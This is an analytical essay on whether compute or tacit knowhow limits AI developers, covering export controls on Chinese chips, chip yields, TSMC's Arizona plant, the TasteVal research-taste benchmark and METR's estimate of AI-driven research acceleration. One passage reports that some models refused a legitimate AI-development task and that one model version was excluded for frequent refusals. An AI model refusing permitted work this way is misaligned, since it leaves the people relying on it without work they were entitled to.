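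One reason for the mismatch is that national totals are a poor guide to how much compute any one developer can use. American cloud companies rent their chips to thousands of customers, and the leading developers use much of their compute to serve users instead of training models. Moonshot may have a larger share of China's compute than Anthropic has of America's. Smuggled and rented chips could also have made the real disadvantage much smaller than 14-fold. Distillation might account for another factor of about three.

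Even so, the result is some evidence against the view that Chinese developers mainly lack knowhow. If they are only a few months behind with several times less compute, they can't also be far less skilled, unless distillation makes up for nearly all of the difference. The best of them may use compute more efficiently than the leaders do. Chips look scarcer than knowhow for these developers, though not for beginners.

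### What the developers say limits them

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This remark is weak evidence by itself, because an executive would probably rather blame US policy than his own engineers. But DeepSeek was more specific in its December 2025 report on V3.2, where it attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having used less training compute than the leading closed models. This explanation is plausible because small distilled models have the same weakness, and DeepSeek had little reason to make up such an admission.

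Others describe a shortage of chips for serving users. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek had to restrict access to its paid service after releasing R1, presumably because it could not meet demand. It also reports that a Tencent cloud executive warned that a lack of advanced chips could slow AI adoption. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that serving customers used up most of the team's compute, while American developers could devote far more compute to research.

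A developer that can't serve many users also collects less feedback from them for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of the same kind of compute as serving users, so a compute shortage that barely affected pre-training in 2024 could hold developers back more now.

### Why the experiment is hard to read

The controls reduced the supply of chips slowly. DeepSeek's parent company had a cluster of about 10,000 chips before the first controls. Nvidia then designed the H800, which calculated as fast as an H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Nvidia could sell it legally in China until October 2023, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them. V3 and R1 mainly show what a good team could do with nearly first-rate chips. Chatham House cites DeepSeek as evidence that developers can work around hardware limits, but these models are poor evidence about the tighter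 rules that followed.

Huawei also had a stockpile of chips. According to AI Frontiers, it worked with a shell company that illegally obtained more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC until 2024. That is about ten times Huawei's expected output for 2025, which a US official told Congress would be only about 200,000 AI chips.

The other half of the test is what happens to people who have chips but not knowhow, and China has some examples of its own. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of the country's AI chips may have been idle, many of them in medium-sized data centres too unreliable to run large models. State-owned companies had bought many of the chips and managed them badly, while DeepSeek could not get enough.

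This fits the knowhow explanation well, because the country's total compute was much less useful without people who could run it. But some of these companies probably bought chips to please the government and never planned to train a frontier model, so the clusters may have sat idle as much from a lack of customers as from a lack of skill.

The November rule may provide better evidence, because it affects Chinese developers unequally. Those that rented most of their compute abroad will lose more than those that owned chips in China. If compute is the main constraint, the heavy renters should fall behind other Chinese developers in 2027, after the licensing deadline on 17 February. If they keep up with less compute, their methods must have improved enough to compensate. However, American developers are also restricting distillation, and the two changes could affect the same companies. Separating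 their effects would require knowing how much compute each developer had rented and how much it had relied on Claude. Licence applications could show the Commerce Department how much each had rented, but the department usually keeps them confidential.

### Chipmaking is a better example of scarce knowhow

The machines in a chip plant can cost more than $100 million each, but owning them is not enough. A silicon wafer goes through more than a thousand steps, and a tiny particle or a slight error in alignment can ruin a chip. Plants therefore measure their yield, the share of chips that work. A simple model of yield is

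yield = e^(−area × defect density)

A large AI chip has an area of about 8 square centimetres. With 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre, about 20% of the chips work. With 0.1, about 45% do, and with 0.05, about 67%. Halving defects from 0.2 to 0.1 can therefore more than double a plant's output of working chips without new machines. Real plants do somewhat better than these figures because they can switch off the faulty part of a chip and sell the rest.

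Engineers find the causes of defects by making chips, examining the bad ones and adjusting the machines. This takes a lot of production, because a small trial will usually miss a fault that appears on one wafer in a thousand. For years Intel had a policy called "Copy Exactly", under which each new plant copied every detail of a successful one, including details nobody had reason to think mattered. Like the TEA laser builders, Intel's experts could not say which details mattered, and copying all of them was an expensive solution.

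SMIC has come quite far without EUV machines. By 2023 it was making 7-nanometre-class chips, which Huawei used in its Mate 60 Pro phone. Its older machines use light with a much longer wavelength, so SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes that line up almost perfectly. Every extra pass takes time and adds a chance of a defect. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, about 37% of chips survive 1,000 steps and about 30% survive 1,200.

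Practice seems to have helped. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's best AI chips had risen from about 20% to nearly 40% in a year. These figures came from unnamed sources, and because TSMC also supplied Huawei, it is less certain how much of the improvement was SMIC's. SMIC also hired Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director, as co-chief executive in 2017. Many observers credit him with much of its progress, as one would expect if ability moves with people.

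But China was still far behind in volume. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Lack of machines, memory and practice all contribute, and their effects are hard to separate because a company needs the machines to get the practice.

TSMC's plant in Arizona is a clearer test of tacit knowhow than export controls are, because the company owned the designs, had the same machines as in Taiwan and had no reason to withhold information from the plant. If documents and equipment were enough, TSMC should have needed only local workers. But in July 2023 it said that production would start in 2025 instead of 2024 because there were too few skilled workers to install the equipment, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. It also sent hundreds of newly hired American engineers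 to Taiwan, many for a year or more. By the summer of 2024, about half of the roughly 2,200 people working at the site had come from Taiwan.

The transfer succeeded. In October 2024, a little over four years after TSMC announced the Arizona project, the head of its American business said early yields there were about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. Construction problems and union disputes caused some of the delay, so transferring knowhow doesn't account for all four years. Still, this is among the best evidence that advanced production needs experienced people even when nothing is kept secret from the people learning it. It also shows that a company willing to teach can move its knowhow to another continent in a few years.

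No company is willing to teach SMIC, so it has to hire individuals or work things out itself. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. It could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for one. If they are right, China will have needed more than ten years after the blocked sale to replace a machine that ASML was already selling. AI developers have taken months to match each other's models, so chipmaking is a poor guide to how slowly AI knowhow spreads.

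### Do the controls slow learning or encourage it?

The case for controlling chipmaking machines starts with how few there are. An EUV machine can weigh 165 tons, only one company makes them, and only a handful of companies have bought one, so governments can know where every machine is. AI chips are much easier to hide. One data-centre company can buy thousands, and an investigator has to find out who is really using them. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) follows an inquiry, begun in 2024, into a Singapore company that officials suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China. By December 2026 there were no public charges. In April, Congress was considering a bill that would require companies to verify where their chips were, which would make chips somewhat easier to track.

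Knowhow is harder to control, but governments can sometimes do it. The October 2022 rules required Americans to get a licence before helping advanced Chinese chip plants. Within days, equipment makers told their American staff to stop serving those customers. This worked because the engineers were identifiable, worked for a few companies, and had to be at the plant to do their jobs. Knowhow about training language models is harder to restrict this way because a researcher can explain much of it in conversation.

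Controls on machines can also deny knowhow indirectly. AI Frontiers argues that without the controls, SMIC would probably have bought many EUV machines and become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Its engineers would then have had years of practice they now lack. This is a guess, but it fits the theory and SMIC's small output fairly well.

However, chip scarcity also gives followers a reason to develop skills they would not need if they could buy better hardware. DeepSeek had to get more out of chips with slow connections, and it became very good at arranging its calculations around that limit. A company with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to try. Chatham House treats such cases as a rational response to the controls and concludes that developers will get around any single restriction.

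Chipmakers can learn the same way. In Hidalgo and Stojkoski's dynamic theory, producers learn by producing, so a ban on foreign chips helps a domestic supplier by giving it customers it would not otherwise have won. Beijing seems to agree, since it limits H200 imports to help domestic suppliers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese chips had already taken over much of the domestic market by the time the H200s arrived.

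But American controls can't account for all of China's practice at making chips, because China was trying to build its own chip industry before 2022 and might have protected it anyway. Epoch AI also forecasts that Huawei's output will shrink relative to Nvidia's, which suggests that the extra practice has not been enough to close the gap, even if Huawei improves every year.

Efficient methods are also harder to keep from competitors than a factory is. DeepSeek published many of its methods, and American developers could apply them to much larger clusters, where they save more compute. The chip shortage may therefore have made Chinese engineers better at their work without giving Chinese developers a lasting advantage. But those engineers keep their experience, which would become more valuable if China later obtained enough chips.

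The evidence that export controls hold followers back is strongest for EUV machines, because SMIC has had to work without them, and without practice in using them, since 2019. The controls on chips have probably delayed Chinese developers by some months and lost them many customers, though smuggling and renting make the size of these effects very uncertain. Neither kind of control has stopped China from training people who can build strong models.

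## Tests of AI systems doing AI research

If an AI model acquired the knowhow that people now learn through practice or from one another, anyone with a copy of its weights would have it too.

### How AI could make knowhow tradable

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI is codifying knowledge that used to be tacit and inalienable, meaning its holder could not transfer it. They use the property-rights theory of the firm, which starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything. People therefore bargain over the proceeds after doing the work, and how hard they work depends partly on what they could earn if bargaining failed.

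Their example is a café manager who learns what her neighbourhood likes to eat. In their model with two managers and a headquarters, the manager's reward for extra effort includes half of what that effort would produce if she worked alone. If headquarters owns the ovens, she can produce nothing alone, so she loses that part of the reward and makes less effort. Headquarters has the same incentives whether or not it owns the ovens, because the ovens are useless to it without her knowledge. So it is more efficient for the manager to own them.

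AI changes this if headquarters can learn local tastes from sales data, because it can then own both the ovens and the knowledge. Central ownership is certain to be more efficient if

λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is how many times more a manager's extra effort produces when headquarters directs both cafés together, and α is the share of that effort's value, before any gain from coordination, that she could produce without headquarters. If α is 0.2, coordination has to make her effort more than 1.6 times as productive. If α is 0, any gain from coordination is enough.

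In an AI company, the chips take the place of the ovens and the engineers take the place of the manager. The company already owns the chips, so the theory is more relevant to pay. An engineer who can take rare knowhow to a rival can demand high pay, but less if the company's own model can do the same work. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to lead to larger firms and more concentrated industries. They also note that the opposite can happen if headquarters' knowledge can be transferred to local managers, which is roughly what happens when a leading developer sells its model.

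Their model assumes that each asset has only one owner. This is true of an oven, but many companies can own copies of the same weights. A skill can also be copied without becoming explicit. Nobody can tell from a model's weights how it chooses experiments, so the skill is still tacit in Polanyi's sense, but a copy of the weights contains all of it.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, give an example of models learning judgement. Eleven leading models barely did better than chance at sorting management research pitches into four levels of quality. Models fine-tuned on journals' publication decisions did much better, even though editors have never been able to fully explain how they make those decisions. The models may have learned the journals' fashions as well as what makes research good. For AI development, the equivalent training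 data would be records of experiments and their results, which the leading developers have the most of and keep private.

### How TasteVal works

Researchers often call the ability to choose good problems and experiments "research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests part of it with eight open-ended tasks in AI development, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks private but describe another that they did not use. In it, the participant gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and chooses 500 million to train a very small model. Only 12 million of the tokens are in Zulu, so the participant has to decide how often to repeat them and how much poor text to discard.

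The participant, either a person or a model, describes experiments but never writes code. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs each experiment and reports the results without interpreting them. This means a model can't do well just because it is a good programmer. Each attempt may use one H100 chip for 40 hours, within a limit of 120 hours overall.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Nvidia. They paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. Each model made six attempts at each task.

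The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a certain score and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. To compare two attempts, Jaffe and Sherburn use the compute each needed to reach the weaker attempt's final score, then average across attempts and tasks. They compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 first and convert the result into a comparison with the experts, because a direct comparison can't show how far a model has surpassed them.

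The second measure is the quality of the final result, on a scale where a deliberately naive solution scores 0 and the best expert attempt scores 1.

| Participant | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Best expert attempts | 1 | 1 |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 0.59 (0.33–1.49) | 0.89 |
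| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0.45 (0.31–0.71) | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

At a multiplier of 2.3, Opus 5.5 would need about 17 chip-hours to get as far as the best expert did in 40. The experts had less practice working through a coding agent, which may have held them back a little. But comparing the models' average attempt with the experts' best attempt favors the experts. An Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282 on average, and an expert's cost $9,123, mostly in pay.

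The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5 months), compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The newest models therefore reach an expert's result much sooner but don't go far beyond it. That is very useful to a newcomer trying to repeat others' work, but less useful to a leader looking for something new.

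### What the models still do badly

Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the AI models' solutions by originality. It found no truly new component in these or in the experts' solutions. Of the experts' solutions, 72% combined published methods in a new way, 20% used an existing recipe, and 8% changed part of a published method. On tasks of this size, good research apparently consists mostly of choosing well among known methods.

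The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. People usually learn to check for this variation from experience or from a supervisor. But the habit is easy to write down, so a developer could probably teach it to the model with an instruction or some training.

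In another test, models had to predict the score of an experiment before it ran, given the results of earlier ones. This is close to what people mean by an experienced researcher's intuition. The best models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between repeating the last score and the best prediction that random variation allows. On the present trend, they would not close 90% of it until late 2030. Jaffe and Sherburn give no human result for comparison.

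All eight tasks come with a quick and reliable score. Jaffe and Sherburn also ran four of them with the score hidden, so the model had to find its own way to measure progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts did not attempt this version, and they would presumably have done worse too.

TasteVal also gives everyone the problem to solve, so it doesn't test how well they choose one. Two other tests suggest that models are weaker at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, but it is clearly below 77%.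 *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' proposals with a leading political scientist's published work. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

The first of these tests measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong, so a model with unusual but excellent judgement would score badly on it. Still, both tests support the same conclusion, and a mistake in choosing the question may waste more time than a mistake in any other part of research.

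The most important thing these tests leave out for frontier AI is scale. A test on one chip can't produce a storage fault like Lablup's, and 40 hours is too short for a problem like SmolLM3's to show up. The model being tested also can't see the code, so it can't find an error in how someone split a model across chips. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that AI systems do worst in rare situations with little data. Very large training runs are rare, and their owners seldom publish what went wrong, so the knowhow they require may be among the last that models learn. But the companies that do these runs have the logs and could train their own models on them.

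### Is AI already speeding up the leading companies?

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was accelerating the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

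They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

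Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Scores could rise faster for reasons other than AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's speed has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. If the speed has risen to only 1.4 times the old rate, with the same share due to AI, AI alone would have raised it to about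 1.3 times.

The pseudonymous commentator dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests that scores in the graph jumped when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and then rose about 1.63 times as fast as before. This explanation fits the data quite well, but it depends on dprkay's guess about which of the unnamed models in the graph is a Mythos model. It matters for forecasts because a jump from a new kind of model might not happen again.

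Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, some of its advantage consists of facts that a rival could use after reading them, which are trade secrets rather than knowhow.

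In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and it doesn't seem to have exaggerated. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of this statement was less certain, and that METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

The amount of code also suggests that AI is helping. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code a day to its software as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. His conclusion assumes a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs. Some of his colleagues disagree with him. Even if he is right, overall progress would speed up by less, because researchers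 still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

The evidence from OpenAI is harder to interpret. METR's Cotra and Denain calculated a sevenfold acceleration from OpenAI's pre-training loss, but this doesn't mean that research was seven times as productive, because the loss has no fixed relation to the amount of research behind it. AI assistance could have contributed, but the published curve doesn't distinguish its effect from that of the larger stock of compute and the solved scaling problem that gw suggests.

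AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic overall by roughly a third to four-fifths. It is still far from replacing experienced researchers, and nobody has shown that a team of beginners would gain as much from the same models.

### If anyone can use the models

If developers keep selling access to their best research models or releasing the weights, a newcomer with enough chips could get from them some of the judgement it would otherwise have to develop or hire people for. This is already possible on TasteVal's small tasks, where Kimi K3, which anyone can download, closed 89% of the gap between the naive solution and the best expert's result.

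This weakens the central claim of the knowhow explanation, that the skill can't be traded, because anyone can now buy it by the hour. A fair test would compare people who have never trained a model with experts on TasteVal's tasks, giving both groups the same help from a model. If the two groups did about equally well, experience would no longer matter much for work of this kind.

However, a company that rents a model can use it only for what the seller allows. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn left out an earlier version of Fable because it refused so many. Relying on a rented model also gives a company's own staff less practice, so the company could struggle if the seller withdrew access.

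Cheap research skill would not necessarily produce many more frontier developers either. A multiplier of 2.3 is like adding 1,300 chips to a cluster of 1,000 used for experiments, or 130,000 to a cluster of 100,000. Both owners do 2.3 times as much useful experimentation as before, but the larger still does 100 times as much as the smaller. If every developer can rent the same research judgement, differences in compute explain more of who leads.

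### If the leaders keep the best models

Developers already use some models before anyone else can. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that this period lasted up to nearly four months for Claude Fable 5. The table assumes that improvements in AI models double research speed every year, roughly in line with METR's estimate for Anthropic over the past year. It compares a leader with followers that have the same chips and equally good staff but get each model later.

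| | Research speed at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Follower with models four months late | 0.79 | 1.59 | 3.17 |
| Follower with models a year late | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

If research speed doubles every year, the follower with a four-month delay always works at 79% of the leader's speed, since 2^(−4/12) is 0.79. The absolute gap also doubles every year, from 0.21 to 0.41 to 0.83 times the leader's starting speed. If research speed doubled every three months, as the TasteVal multiplier has, the same delay would leave the follower at 40% of the leader's speed. But that multiplier applies only to experiments, so yearly doubling is a better guide to research as a whole.

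If both start with equally good models to sell, the follower's lag in time grows towards four months and then stops growing, because by then the follower is doing what the leader did four months earlier. The outcome changes if the follower is also slower for some other reason, such as having fewer chips. In the next table, the lag is how much later a follower reaches the point that the leader had reached at the end of each year.

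| Follower | Lag after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chips and staff, leader's models four months late | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| Half as fast with the same models, leader's models four months late | 10 months | 13 months | 15 months |
| Half as fast with the same models, has to build its own research models | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |

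The slower follower's lag levels off at 16 months if it can keep using the leader's models, because the leader's progress then speeds up the follower's research too. If it has to rely on its own models, each step takes it twice as long as the leader, and the lag keeps growing. Access to models therefore matters most to followers that are already short of other resources, such as chips or staff. A follower with equal chips and staff that started six months behind would stay six months behind even without access, although the gap in ability would keep growing.

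These figures leave out everything else that helps followers, such as published papers, new staff and distillation. They also assume that research keeps speeding up. A bottleneck could still prevent this, although *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says METR's report found none.

Human researchers may be such a bottleneck. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to see when AI-driven progress in algorithms could sustain itself. If AI did all the research, progress could sustain itself for most plausible values of the return to better researchers, an important but uncertain number. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress could sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The knowhow that models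 still lack would therefore limit how fast the leaders could extend their lead.

A thief could also steal a research model that a company keeps to itself, whereas acquiring its researchers' knowhow would require hiring many of them away. But the advantage from the theft would not last. If the multiplier for the leaders' models kept doubling every three months, the stolen model would be a quarter as efficient as the newest one after six months.
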